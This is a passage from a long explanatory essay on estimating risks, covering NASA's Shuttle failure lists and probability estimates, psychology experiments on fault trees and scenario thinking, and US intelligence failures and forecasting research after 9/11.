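So NASA had described the accident more than three years in advance, but failed in how it ranked the problem and responded to it. The entry named the part, how it would fail and the result. Its omission of cold, which stiffens rubber, was the one partial failure of imagination. The forecast for Challenger's joints was 31°F, and no earlier launch had been colder than 53°F. Engineers at the booster's manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, raised this the night before, but they could not prove that the cold made the launch unsafe, and managers overruled them.

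### Two thousand equal priorities

NASA managers told the National Research Council that the most critical items all deserved equal attention because any of them could be catastrophic. The council replied that equal attention could be dangerous because it took senior managers' time away from the most likely failures. Before the Challenger accident, the orbiter, which carried the crew, had 56 Criticality 1 failures in flight, and none led to the worst case on the list. The council noted that analysts may find several million sequences that lead to a core melt in a typical nuclear plant, but that five or ten of them account for 90% of the risk.

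After the accident NASA reviewed the whole list under stricter rules, and the top two categories grew to 4,686 items. The review had little influence on the 159 changes that NASA decided on before the next flight. Most were meant to fix problems that engineers already knew about from flights and tests. Of 48 changes to the orbiter, only four came from the list or the related hazard analyses.

NASA also drew up a scheme for ranking the items with words such as "likely" and "unlikely". The council showed how this could fail. Suppose one fault is likely to occur but unlikely to be disastrous, and another is the reverse. Described in these words, the two look equal. But if the first occurs on one flight in 100 and is disastrous one time in 100, it destroys one flight in 10,000. If the second occurs on one flight in 100,000 and is disastrous half the time, it destroys one in 200,000.

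An appendix to the council's report estimates the risk of a booster seal leak, using data from the 23 earlier flights whose boosters NASA had recovered. A curve fitted to those data gives a 95% chance that the first ring would erode at each of the six joints at 31°F, compared with about 3% at 70°F. Gas had leaked past 7 of the 24 first rings that eroded, and in 2 of those 7 cases it had also eroded the second ring. Multiplying that 95% by these two fractions gives about an 8% chance per joint that the second ring would erode. Nobody knew how often an eroded second ring would fail. If it failed one time in four, the chance of a leak somewhere on the flight was between 1% and 12%.

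The analysts knew in hindsight which part to study and that temperature mattered. They also had to extrapolate to 22 degrees below the coldest previous launch. Still, waiting for a warmer day would have done little harm, and even a 1% chance of losing the crew would have justified it.

### One in 100 or one in 100,000

NASA did have some probability estimates. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Rogers Commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman found that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at about one in 100 per flight, while managers put it at one in 100,000. Feynman pointed out that at the managers' rate, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

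The record of other rockets supported the engineers. A safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about one in 24. Feynman thought a failure rate of one in 50 was fair for a mature design, and that special care might bring the rate a little below one in 100. The Shuttle used two such rockets, which doubled the risk.

The managers' figure seems to have started as a guess about the boosters. NASA had to study launch accidents because the Shuttle would carry Galileo, a space probe containing plutonium. According to Jones, the first study found that boosters had historically failed about one time in 40, but NASA told the analysts to assume one in 1,000 or even one in 10,000. In an internal analysis, NASA used one in 100,000. According to Paté-Cornell and Dillon, NASA required analysts to treat its experts' opinions as data, and those experts supplied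 the one in 100,000 figure without any formal analysis. In a 1985 document, NASA argued that because the Shuttle carried people, its chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant that the chance was close to 1 or ought to be.

Feynman used a rough method to estimate the risk from the Shuttle's main engines. The engines had run for 250,000 seconds in tests and flights and had failed seriously about 16 times, 13 of them in the first half of that time. Engineers had apparently fixed most of the causes. Feynman guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one surprise. An engine ran for about 500 seconds per mission, so he expected at least one surprise per 500 engine flights, before counting the known problems. This estimate covers problems nobody had yet identified, and anyone who disagrees with it can see which step to dispute. NASA's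 managers put the total risk from the engines at one in 100,000, while Marshall's engineers put it at one in 300.

An estimate with no method behind it can do more harm than no estimate. Twenty-four safe flights could not support a figure of one in 100,000. Even if the true risk had been one in 20, the chance of 24 successes in a row would have been 29%. A manager with no estimate might have noticed how little the record proved. The official figure made the risk look settled, and because it had not been calculated, nobody had a reason to recalculate it when O-rings were damaged. When a ring eroded a third of the way to the depth at which it failed in tests, officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the rings were not designed to erode at all, so any erosion meant something was wrong.

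### Later estimates

After Challenger, NASA commissioned trial PRAs of two Shuttle systems. Paté-Cornell and Dillon report that a small number of items on the list accounted for most of the risk, and that the analysts found several important scenarios that NASA's earlier analyses had missed. Items below Criticality 1 could account for as much as 30% of the risk, which a team working only on the top category would have overlooked.

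Studies of the whole Shuttle followed, one for the Galileo launch and a broader one in 1995. Both can be compared with the final record:

| Source | Chance of losing a Shuttle, per flight | Losses to expect in 135 flights |
|---|---|---|
| Managers before Challenger | 1 in 100,000 | 0.001 |
| Engineers before Challenger | 1 in 100 | 1.4 |
| Galileo study (median) | 1 in 78 | 1.7 |
| 1995 study | 1 in 230 to 1 in 76 | 0.6 to 1.8 |
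| Actual record | 1 in 68 | 2 |

The chance of two or more losses would have been about one in a million at the managers' figure and 39% at the engineers'. The two later studies deserve only moderate credit, because both were done with knowledge of the Challenger loss and the 1995 study assumed that a number of components added negligible risk. They also describe a Shuttle with redesigned boosters, which had one loss in 110 flights after Challenger.

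The risk also fell considerably over time, which the average doesn't show. Around 2011, near the end of the program, NASA's safety analysts used their latest model and the full flight history to recalculate the risk of earlier missions. They estimated roughly one in 10 for the early flights and about one in 90 for the last ones. By that estimate, even the engineers of 1986 were too optimistic by a factor of ten, and the Shuttle had only about an 8% chance of completing its first 24 flights safely. Either NASA was very lucky or the new estimate is somewhat too high, and 24 flights are too few to tell which. The recalculation included faults that nobody had understood in 1981, which fits Everett and Dezfuli's warning that analysts know only some of a new system's dangers.

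### Would numbers have saved Columbia?

In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's external fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. It made a hole in the heat-resistant panels on the wing's front edge. When Columbia re-entered the atmosphere on February 1, hot gas entered the hole and destroyed the wing.

The best evidence that quantification would have helped is a study that NASA commissioned in the early 1990s, after several flights had come back with damaged heat-shield tiles. According to Paté-Cornell and Dillon's summary, the study found that the black tiles on the orbiter's underside contributed about 10% of the total risk of losing a Shuttle, and that 15% of those tiles accounted for 85% of that share. Only two tiles had failed in flight, one of them after a hit from debris that probably came from the tank's insulation. The study identified such hits as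 part of the risk and noted that different NASA centers managed the tank and the tiles. In 2001, two years before the accident, Paté-Cornell and Dillon cited foam hitting the tiles as an example of a risk that analysts would miss if they studied each system separately.

There is also evidence that probability estimates could have missed the danger. The study ranked tiles, but the foam broke a carbon panel, a different part of the heat shield. Foam had hit orbiters on many flights without destroying one, so an estimate based on past strikes would have been reassuring unless the analysts had considered larger pieces and weaker targets separately. NASA's Shuttle model, still under development in 2001, was poorly suited to the problem. One team modeled the orbiter and another the tank, with only some links between them, and the software could not properly handle outside events or a single cause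 that affected several systems.

A good PRA would probably have ranked foam as a serious danger to the tiles, though it might well have missed the danger to the panels. Identifying the danger to the tiles could have been enough, because better insulation on the tank would have protected both. But NASA had the tile study for about a decade, and foam kept falling off the tank. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *The Accident's Organizational Causes* (2003) found that Shuttle safety staff had often accepted critical risks without any supporting analysis, even when they had the tools to do the analysis.

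## Experiments on incomplete lists and imagined scenarios

The reactor and Shuttle cases can't isolate the effect of a list on its users, because no one gave two similar teams different versions of the same list. Psychologists have made that comparison in experiments by removing entries from a list, or adding detail to one, and seeing how readers' estimates change.

### The car that would not start

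In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published a test of how people read fault trees. Their tree showed why a car might fail to start, with six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief) and a seventh for all other problems. Participants imagined 100 trips delayed by a car that would not start and divided them among the branches. The instructions warned that the named categories "probably don't cover all possibilities" (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, *Facts vs. Fears*, 1980).

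The researchers showed the full tree to 93 people, who put 7.8% of the failures under "all other problems" and a total of 39% under the starting, ignition and mischief branches. Two smaller groups of students saw trees with branches missing. The first group's tree lacked those three branches. If these students had fully allowed for the missing branches, they would have added the 39% to "all other problems", for a total of 46.8%, but they put only 14% there. The second group's tree lacked the battery, fuel and engine branches, and these students also put far too little under "all other problems". The researchers then repeated the test with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience.

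| Readers of the shortened tree | Share they gave to "all other problems" | Share if they had ignored the missing branches | Share consistent with the full tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students (no starting, ignition or mischief) | 14% | 13% | 47% |
| 26 students (no battery, fuel or engine) | 23% | 17% | 61% |
| 16 mechanics (no starting, ignition or mischief) | 22% | 10% | 44% |

The third column shows the estimates people would give if they ignored the missing branches and scaled up the rest to 100%. The first group of students came very close to doing this. The mechanics noticed that something was missing, but they adjusted their estimates by only about 40% of the right amount. Their figures are less certain, because only 13 mechanics saw the full tree and 16 saw the shortened one.

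The last column measures consistency between groups, not accuracy, because the researchers didn't check the answers against repair records. The people who saw the full tree may have been wrong too. But the groups' answers to the same question about the same cars were too far apart for both to be right.

A second experiment gave the same result. More worryingly, people who saw a shortened tree also gave a lower estimate of the overall chance that a car would fail to start. An incomplete list can therefore distort both the ranking of the threats and the estimate of the total danger.

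The original paper, which Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein republished in *Fault Trees* (2012), also reports that a branch seemed more important when the tree split it into two. Adding detail without splitting a branch had only small effects. A threat register with one entry for floods and three for kinds of cyber attack will therefore tend to make cyber attacks look more important, even if the divisions were chosen for convenience.

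### Why readers overlook what is missing

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations. The first was availability: people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, and the words "all other problems" bring few to mind. The second was ambiguity. A corroded cable might count as a battery problem or a starting problem, so a reader whose tree has no starting branch may reasonably put it under the battery. The third was credibility, the idea that readers trust whoever drew the tree to have included the main causes and infer that anything left out is rare.

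The credibility explanation would have been the most reassuring, because it would have meant that readers were drawing a sensible conclusion from a source they trusted. Russo and Kolzow tested it by varying the credibility of the tree's cover story. They tested availability and ambiguity by looking separately at which causes people thought of and how they sorted them. Credibility explained none of the underestimate. Availability was a broad problem, and any ambiguity that a tree's designers could not remove made it worse.

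Asking readers to think of more causes before they give a number can backfire. In an experiment in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000), people who listed more reasons for a failure gave "all other problems" a smaller share than people who listed fewer. Listing many reasons was harder, and people seem to have taken the difficulty as a sign that such problems were rare. In further experiments, people who knew little about the subject relied on how hard the search felt, while those who knew more relied on what they had found. This second group was also more accurate, though like the mechanics they still left too little room for what was missing. Asking for a longer list therefore seems safer with specialists than with a general audience.

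### Parts that add up to more than the whole

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed a general account of such errors. On their theory, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has some amount of support, *s*, which is the strength of the evidence it brings to mind. The judged probability of A rather than B is A's share of the total support:

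P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

People usually find more support for a description that names its parts than for one that lumps them together, because the names remind them of possibilities they would otherwise neglect.

Suppose a company's website goes down, and the cause must be an attack, a hardware fault or a staff mistake. One employee's support for these causes is 4, 3 and 3, so she would give them 40%, 30% and 30% if she considered all three side by side. Now suppose her manager asks about each cause separately, so she compares it with "some other cause". Suppose also that lumping the other two causes together halves their support.

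| Cause in the question | Support for it | Support for "some other cause" | Judged probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 4 | 3 | 57% |
| Hardware fault | 3 | 3.5 | 46% |
| Staff mistake | 3 | 3.5 | 46% |
| **Total** | | | **149%** |

The contradiction appears only when someone adds up the three answers. Each looks fine by itself, and if she says 57% for an attack, she will also say 43% for no attack, as she should. An organization that has separate teams estimate one threat each is asking its questions the same way, so it should expect a total that is too high. The threats may still be ranked correctly, as they are here, unless one team has divided its threat into more pieces than the others.

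The theory fits both results from the car study. Removing a branch moves its contents into "all other problems", where they lose support, and splitting a branch adds support. Tversky and Koehler also found that the error was smaller when people judged frequencies instead of probabilities, which is a reason to ask how many cases in 100 have a given cause. But participants in the car study were asked in that way and still made large errors.

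Naming the parts does not always raise the estimate. Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski compared lumped descriptions with descriptions that named an example, varied how typical the example was, and did not find the effect that support theory predicts. They were testing the idea that people understand a category through its typical members. If that is right, naming a typical member adds little, because readers already have it in mind. A longer list would then change an estimate more if it added entries readers would not have thought of.

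### Invasions and broken relations

Adding detail to a single entry can also raise its estimated probability, though by the rules of probability the added detail should lower it. Every case in which A and B both happen is a case in which B happens, so A and B together can't be more likely than B alone. Judging otherwise is called the conjunction fallacy.

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations that year. The average estimate (a geometric mean, which limits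 the influence of very high answers) was 0.14% for the suspension alone and more than three times as high, 0.47%, for the invasion and suspension together.

The forecasters made a smaller error about oil. They gave a 0.22% probability to a 30% fall in American oil consumption, and 0.36% to the same fall together with a dramatic rise in prices. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that the gap was smaller because a large fall in consumption already makes people think of a price rise. A suspension of diplomatic relations makes fewer people think of an invasion of Poland.

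Each forecaster saw only one version, so none of them contradicted themselves directly. This design also rules out the explanation that people compared the two versions and took "suspension" to mean "suspension without an invasion". In other experiments, people made the mistake even when they saw both statements. Of 115 students, 58% thought a man picked at random from a health survey was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. When the statement about age concerned an unrelated man, the share fell to 29%.

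Much of the error therefore comes from the link between the parts. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that readers naturally judge how likely the effect would be if the cause occurred. A break in relations would be quite likely if Russia invaded Poland, and that high probability raises readers' estimate for the two events together, even though the invasion itself is unlikely.

They also warned that scenarios favor outcomes that follow from a series of likely steps over outcomes that can come about in many unlikely ways. Suppose a plan has five steps, each with an 80% chance of success if the earlier ones have succeeded. Every step sounds probable, but the whole plan has only a 33% chance of success. Now suppose a machine has 50 parts, each with an independent 1% chance of a failure that would stop it. The chance that at least one part stops the machine is 39%, even though a story about any particular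 part sounds far-fetched. A planner who judged each outcome by its most plausible story would wrongly think the plan was more likely to succeed than the machine was to stop.

Tversky and Kahneman still thought scenarios were useful for stimulating the imagination, showing that an outcome is feasible and setting bounds on its probability. They objected to using scenarios as the main way of estimating probabilities. They also found that people can recognize the rule when someone points it out. In a problem about betting on rolls of a die, 76% of students picked the correct argument over a tempting wrong one. A similar argument was much less effective when the question was about a woman's job and politics.

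### Tetlock's exercises on Canada and Japan

Consultants sell scenario exercises to businesses as a cure for overconfidence. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested that claim on political experts and reported the results in chapter 7 of *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), a book based on almost 20 years of scored forecasts. His most accurate experts were "foxes", who draw on many ideas and distrust grand theories, rather than "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, reports that when events surprised them, foxes changed their minds by 59% of the amount that Bayes' theorem required, and hedgehogs by only 19%. If imagining other futures opens people's minds, hedgehogs should have gained the most from the exercises.

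Tetlock had experts explore possible futures for Canada, where Quebec might secede, and for the Japanese economy. In the Canadian exercise, they first gave probabilities for a few broad outcomes, which added up to 1.0, as they should. They then worked through more specific paths, which combined election results, referendum results, economic downturns and degrees of acrimony, and gave each a probability. The total rose to 1.58 on average, and to 2.09 for foxes.

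Across the exercises in Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment*, according to LeCompte, imagining a scenario raised its estimated probability more for specialists in the subject than for other professionals, and more for scenarios of change than for the status quo. Adding detail made the inflation worse. Foxes were more vulnerable than hedgehogs because they took the stories seriously. The economist Bryan Caplan wrote on Econlib that hedgehogs avoided an embarrassing error by dogmatically scoffing at odd possibilities.

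Estimates that add up to more than 100% are easy to scale down, but scaling does not remove the distortion that imagining scenarios introduced. Suppose an expert starts with a 25% chance that Canada will break up. She then imagines five ways it could break up, at 15% each, and two ways it could hold together, at 40% each. The total is 155%. After scaling, the chance of a breakup is 48%, almost double her original estimate, mainly because she imagined more ways for Canada to break up than to hold together.

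When Tetlock confronted the experts with the contradiction, hedgehogs tended to go back to their original forecasts, while foxes moved their final estimates toward the proportions they had produced during the exercise. Collins reports that this shift reduced the foxes' accuracy to the hedgehogs' level.

The evidence about accuracy is limited. Caplan notes that the exercises led experts to raise their probabilities for events that did not happen. But Quebec's voters rejected independence in 1995 by only about one percentage point, and had they approved it, the experts who had raised their estimates of a breakup might have looked farsighted. The totals are stronger evidence of error, because the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes can't add up to 158%, whatever happens later.

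Experts tend to remember their old forecasts as closer to the truth than they were, and thinking through how events could have gone differently did partly correct their memories. Scenario training may also help if it warns against assigning probabilities that add up to more than 1.0. In a randomized trial reported in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) found that such training improved forecasts, though less than training in probability did.

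### Imagining failure and working alone

Tetlock's experts estimated probabilities for many scenarios at once, while in other techniques, people look for weaknesses in a single belief or plan. In a 1980 experiment by Asher Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, people chose between two answers to a question and said how confident they were. Those who first wrote down a reason why their answer might be wrong were better calibrated, meaning their confidence matched their accuracy more closely. Writing down a reason in favor of the answer did not help. People seem to think of supporting reasons without prompting, so only being asked for an opposing reason made them consider anything new.

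A pre-mortem, popularized by the psychologist Gary Klein, applies the same idea to a plan. A team supposes that its plan has already failed, and each member writes down why. Part of the case for it comes from a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington, in which people gave more reasons for an outcome when they treated it as certain than as possible. The study counted the reasons but did not establish that they were correct. Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins tested the pre-mortem itself in 2010 on a plan for dealing with a flu epidemic. It lowered people's confidence in the plan more than listing pros and cons did.

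Lowering people's confidence helps only if they were too confident. That is usually a fair assumption about people judging their own plans, and it was true of Tetlock's hedgehogs. The foxes' forecasts were already better, so they had less to gain from extra doubt and more to lose. A pre-mortem is therefore safer for finding problems with a plan than for estimating how often such plans fail.

Research on brainstorming suggests that people should begin such lists alone. In 1958 Donald Taylor, Paul Berry and Clifford Block compared groups of four with sets of four people who worked separately, whose ideas they pooled after removing duplicates. The separate workers produced nearly twice as many ideas. Michael Diehl and Wolfgang Stroebe found in 1987 that the main cause was taking turns, because only one group member can speak at a time and the others forget or drop ideas while they wait. Mellers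 and colleagues mention that teams also often fail to look for information that only some members have.

These experiments mostly used creative tasks, such as finding uses for an object, and having more ideas does not guarantee that the important one is among them. But the members of a HAZOP team could, with little extra effort, each write down possible departures from the plan before they meet, then use the meeting to combine the lists and work out the consequences.

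### Errors that a complete list does not prevent

People can misjudge how common something is even when the list in front of them is complete. Slovic and colleagues describe a study in which people learned how many Americans died in motor vehicle accidents each year and then estimated the deaths from 40 other listed causes. They judged homicide and stroke to be about equally common causes of death, although stroke killed about 11 times as many people. Their errors resembled the pattern of coverage in two newspapers, which printed about three times as many articles about homicides as about deaths from disease.

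The wording of the question can matter even more. Fischhoff and Donald MacGregor asked four groups how deadly the same list of conditions was, wording the question differently for each group, and converted the answers to deaths per 100,000 people affected. For heart attacks, the estimate was 13,011 when people gave the death rate directly, but 131, about a hundredth of that, when they said how many people survived for each one who died. The true figure was 16,250.

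Specialists also set their margins of error too narrowly. Seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before the clay under it gave way, and each gave a range that should have had a 50% chance of containing the answer. None of the ranges contained the actual height. Slovic and colleagues point out that the 1975 reactor study set its ranges by a method that produced the same overconfidence in experiments, which supports the Lewis review's main criticism.

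Omissions come from the list, but assigning them too little probability is an error of estimation, since the students in the car study knew that their list was incomplete. The effects of splitting and detail need both methods. The author of a list decides how to divide and describe the threats, but these choices distort priorities only when someone uses the list to judge likelihood. If one entry is more vivid than another, an engineer who checks every valve on the list is unaffected, but a manager who uses the list to decide which valves to check may choose the wrong ones.

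It is therefore safer to use past experience to estimate the total, and the share due to unlisted causes, before reading the list. Feynman similarly estimated surprises in the Shuttle's engines from their record of failures.

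## US intelligence after 9/11: imagination exercises and forecasting tournaments

American intelligence agencies have tried both methods on real threats. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, critics told them to use more imagination. After the agencies wrongly concluded in 2002 that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, they also began funding research on better probability estimates.

On September 11, 2001, al Qaeda hijackers flew airliners into the World Trade Center in New York and the Pentagon near Washington, killing nearly 3,000 people. *Foresight—and Hindsight*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's 2004 report, blamed failures of imagination, policy, capabilities and management. The failure of imagination became the best-known charge, although the chapter shows that quite a few people had imagined such an attack.

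### Aircraft as weapons

In 1994, an Algerian group hijacked an airliner, possibly intending to crash it into the Eiffel Tower. The next year, an accomplice in a plot to bomb airliners told the Philippine authorities that he had discussed flying a plane into the headquarters of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). In August 1998, US intelligence received a report that a Libyan group wanted to fly an aircraft into the World Trade Center. A month later, another source described a plot to fly an aircraft full of explosives into an American city, but nobody could confirm either report.

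Some officials went further and worked through scenarios. Richard Clarke, who coordinated counterterrorism at the White House, ran an exercise in 1998 in which terrorists loaded a small jet with explosives and flew it toward Washington. Pentagon officials said they could send up fighters but had no procedure for getting the president's orders on when to shoot. Military planners preparing an exercise about a war in Korea also considered adding a scenario in which a hijacked airliner from overseas hit the Pentagon, but they dropped it as unrealistic and a distraction from the main subject.

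The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) came closest to anticipating the 9/11 attacks. In August 1999 its intelligence office described a few main ways al Qaeda might hijack a plane, including a suicide hijacking. The analysts thought this unlikely because they assumed al Qaeda wanted to bargain for the release of prisoners, which a suicide hijacking would not allow.

Clarke told the commission that a warning about suicide hijackings would have been one more speculative theory among many, because the government received tens or even hundreds of thousands of warnings about terrorism. NASA's managers had a similar problem with some 2,400 critical items on the Shuttle. The comparison is somewhat unfair to NASA, though, because warnings about terrorism mostly concern particular plots, and many plots use the same few methods. The FAA's paper had only a handful of scenarios, so the suicide hijacking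 was not hard to find there, but the analysts had given it a low priority.

The 9/11 Commission replied that the agencies already had a way to deal with such scenarios. Since the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, they had developed a method for avoiding surprise: think about how an enemy might attack, identify signs that would precede the most dangerous attacks, collect intelligence on those signs, and prepare defenses. The CIA's counterterrorism analysts never applied this method to hijacked aircraft. The commission argued that if they had looked at the problem from al Qaeda's side, they would soon have seen that the hard part was finding a pilot who could fly a large jet and was willing to die. Suspects taking flying lessons would then have been a sign to watch for.

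Such signs did appear. In July 2001 an FBI report described possible terrorist interest in aircraft training in Arizona. In August, agents arrested Zacarias Moussaoui after he behaved suspiciously at a flight school in Minnesota, and the CIA's director received a briefing headed "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly". The briefing had no effect on the government's warnings. The commission's exercise was much easier than it would have been in 2000, because the commission already knew which scenario to analyze.

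Past deaths were a poor guide to the danger. Al Qaeda had killed fewer than 50 Americans before September 2001. In a memo a week before the attacks, Clarke described a school of thought that saw the group as a nuisance, killing about 20 Americans every 18 to 24 months. At that rate, al Qaeda would have needed more than 200 years to kill as many people as died on September 11. Even Clarke, who was trying to alarm his colleagues, asked them to imagine only hundreds of deaths.

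The commission listed stronger cockpit doors, better passenger screening and different training for air crews as precautions. These would also have helped against ordinary hijackings, so the government could have justified them without believing that a suicide attack was likely.

### Red cells and structured techniques

Within days of the attacks, the CIA set up a Red Cell, a small group assigned to write speculative papers that challenged the agency's usual views. In 2004 Congress required intelligence agencies to use structured analytic techniques, step-by-step procedures meant to counter errors of judgment. Several of them, including red teaming, are exercises in imagination. In "what if" analysis, analysts assume that an event has already happened and explain how it came about, much as in a pre-mortem. In high-impact, low-probability analysis, they take an event that most colleagues consider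 unlikely, describe several ways it could happen and list the early signs of each.

All three techniques put off the question of how likely the event is. That might have helped the FAA's analysts, who stopped examining suicide hijackings once they had a reason to think them unlikely. But imagining a scenario in detail can make it seem more likely, as it did in Tetlock's exercises on Canada and Japan.

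The agencies adopted most of these techniques because they seemed sensible, without testing them. Researchers have since run controlled tests of one of the best known, analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). In ACH, an analyst makes a table with the possible explanations across the top and the evidence down the side, then rates how consistent each piece of evidence is with each explanation. The analyst chooses the explanation with the least evidence against it, without counting the evidence in favor. ACH is meant to reduce confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence for what one already believes.

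Ignoring favorable evidence can lead to the wrong answer. Suppose a factory burns down, and an investigator initially considers sabotage and an accident equally likely. Three independent clues are each three times as likely if the cause was sabotage than if it was an accident, although all are consistent with an accident. A fourth clue is half as likely if the cause was sabotage. By Bayes' theorem, the odds of sabotage are 3 × 3 × 3 × ½, or 13.5 to 1, a probability of 93%. An investigator using analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) might count one mark against sabotage and none against an accident, and conclude that the fire was an accident.

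Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use this technique (ACH) or work without it. Those trained in ACH did not follow all of its steps. The researchers found mixed evidence on whether ACH reduced confirmation bias, and some evidence that it made judgments less consistent and less accurate.

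ACH has also done poorly in other tests. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (2020) describes an experiment in which ACH reduced neither confirmation bias nor the influence of the order in which people saw the evidence. In another experiment, analysts judged which of four fictional tribes a detainee belonged to. The researchers gave them the size of each tribe and the probability of each clue, so there was a correct answer. Analysts who used ACH gave less coherent probabilities than a control group and were marginally less accurate. ACH has no step that makes analysts check whether the probabilities of competing explanations add up to 100%.

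These results are a good reason not to rely on ACH for estimating probabilities. They are weak evidence about red cells and "what if" analysis, because the analysts received a complete list of explanations and only had to weigh them. A test of an imagination exercise would have to measure whether people found important scenarios they would otherwise have missed.

### What "serious possibility" meant

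Analysts made a different mistake about Iraq. They were too sure that it had chemical and biological weapons, rather than failing to imagine that it might. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) point out in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* that the 2002 intelligence estimate used phrases such as "we assess" and "we judge". Readers could tell from these phrases only that the analysts thought a statement was probably true.

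Intelligence officers had argued about such phrases for decades. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), Sherman Kent, a senior CIA official, described a quarrel that began with a 1951 estimate he had helped to write. The estimate described an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies as a "serious possibility". When a State Department official asked him what odds he had in mind, Kent said about 65%. The official was startled, because he and his colleagues had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had approved the wording, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

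Kent and a colleague drew up a table to fix the meaning of a few phrases:

| Phrase | Probability | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | about 6 points |
| Probable | 75% | about 12 points |
| Chances about even | 50% | about 10 points |
| Probably not | 30% | about 10 points |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | about 5 points |

They had started with eleven phrases but decided the evidence could not support such fine distinctions. They reserved the word "possible" for events that analysts could neither rule out nor put odds on. Kent hoped the word would prompt readers to make contingency plans, but warned that it would lose its effect if analysts used it too often for minor matters. Forty years later, Clarke described much the same problem with warnings about terrorism.

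Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he called "poets", thought his definitions gave language a bogus precision. They also argued that many readers would ignore the definitions. Kent admitted this and gave up trying to get an agreed vocabulary.

The FAA's paper on hijacking shows why the definitions mattered. Kent took "unlikely" to mean about a one in four chance. If the FAA's analysts had meant that, a suicide hijacking should have been among the government's most urgent concerns, whereas the government might reasonably have left a one in 1,000 risk for later. Friedman and colleagues describe a case in which similar confusion had serious results. Before the failed Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the US military's Joint Chiefs of Staff thought that the plan to invade Cuba with exiles had about a 30% chance of success. They told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance", which he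 took to mean that the odds were good.

### How much accuracy words lose

Numbers improve on phrases only if analysts can tell a 60% chance from a 70% chance. Friedman and colleagues tested this with 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 volunteers made between 2011 and 2015 on 380 questions about world politics. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, a squared-error measure on which lower is better. They then rounded each forecast to the middle of the range that a phrase covers and calculated how much the scores worsened. If "high confidence" covers 67% to 100%, for example, a forecast of 95% becomes 83%.

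The table shows the average increase in error for three official ways of expressing uncertainty. Superforecasters are people in the top 2% for accuracy in a given year.

| Forecasters | Seven official phrases, from "remote" to "almost certain" | Low, moderate or high confidence | Phrases like "we judge" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.7% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained people working alone | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
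| Trained people in teams | 0.8% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 6.1% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

Kent's poets were wrong about the vaguest phrases, which lose a lot of information, but partly right about a well-chosen list of seven, which loses very little for most forecasters. The figures for superforecasters look more dramatic than they are because their errors were tiny to begin with. Someone who gives a 2% chance to an event that does not happen has an error of 0.0004. Rounding the forecast to 17% raises the error about 70 times, to 0.028, which is still a good score.

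The results for low probabilities matter most for rare threats. When forecasts are rounded to seven equal ranges, the lowest runs from 0% to 14%, so 1% and 10% become the same forecast. Rounding within this range increased superforecasters' errors by 86% on average, compared with 2% for forecasts near 50%. Across all forecasters, the average increase in the lowest range was only 3%, and rounding slightly improved accuracy on the median question. The best forecasters could usefully distinguish between small probabilities, but most people's distinctions added little.

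The volunteers gave numbers, and the researchers turned them into words afterwards. The test therefore doesn't capture what happens when a reader misunderstands a phrase, as Kennedy did, and it probably understates how much worse words are than numbers. The forecasts were also mostly short-range, made an average of 76 days before the question closed. Within those limits, the results give agencies little reason to avoid numbers. Brief training and teamwork predicted who could make fine distinctions, but education and mathematical ability did not.

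### A trial of scenario and probability training

The forecasts came from a tournament that the intelligence agencies' research arm, IARPA, began in 2011. Five university teams competed to give the most accurate probabilities for events that mattered to US foreign policy. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, included Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers and ran randomized experiments on its own forecasters.

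Mellers and colleagues began the first year with 2,246 people, all with at least a bachelor's degree. Of these, 653 traded in a prediction market, whose results the paper does not include. The researchers randomly assigned the other 1,593 to no training, scenario training or probability training. They also assigned each person to work alone, to work alone but see the spread of others' forecasts, or to work in an online team of up to 25. That made nine groups of about 177 people each. About 7% dropped out during the year.

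Each training module took about 45 minutes. In the scenario module, people learned to think of new futures, consider more possibilities and draw decision trees. They also learned to avoid predicting too much change and giving mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that add up to more than 100%. In the probability module, people learned to start from the base rate (how often similar events had happened before), average estimates from different sources, extrapolate trends and watch for overconfidence.

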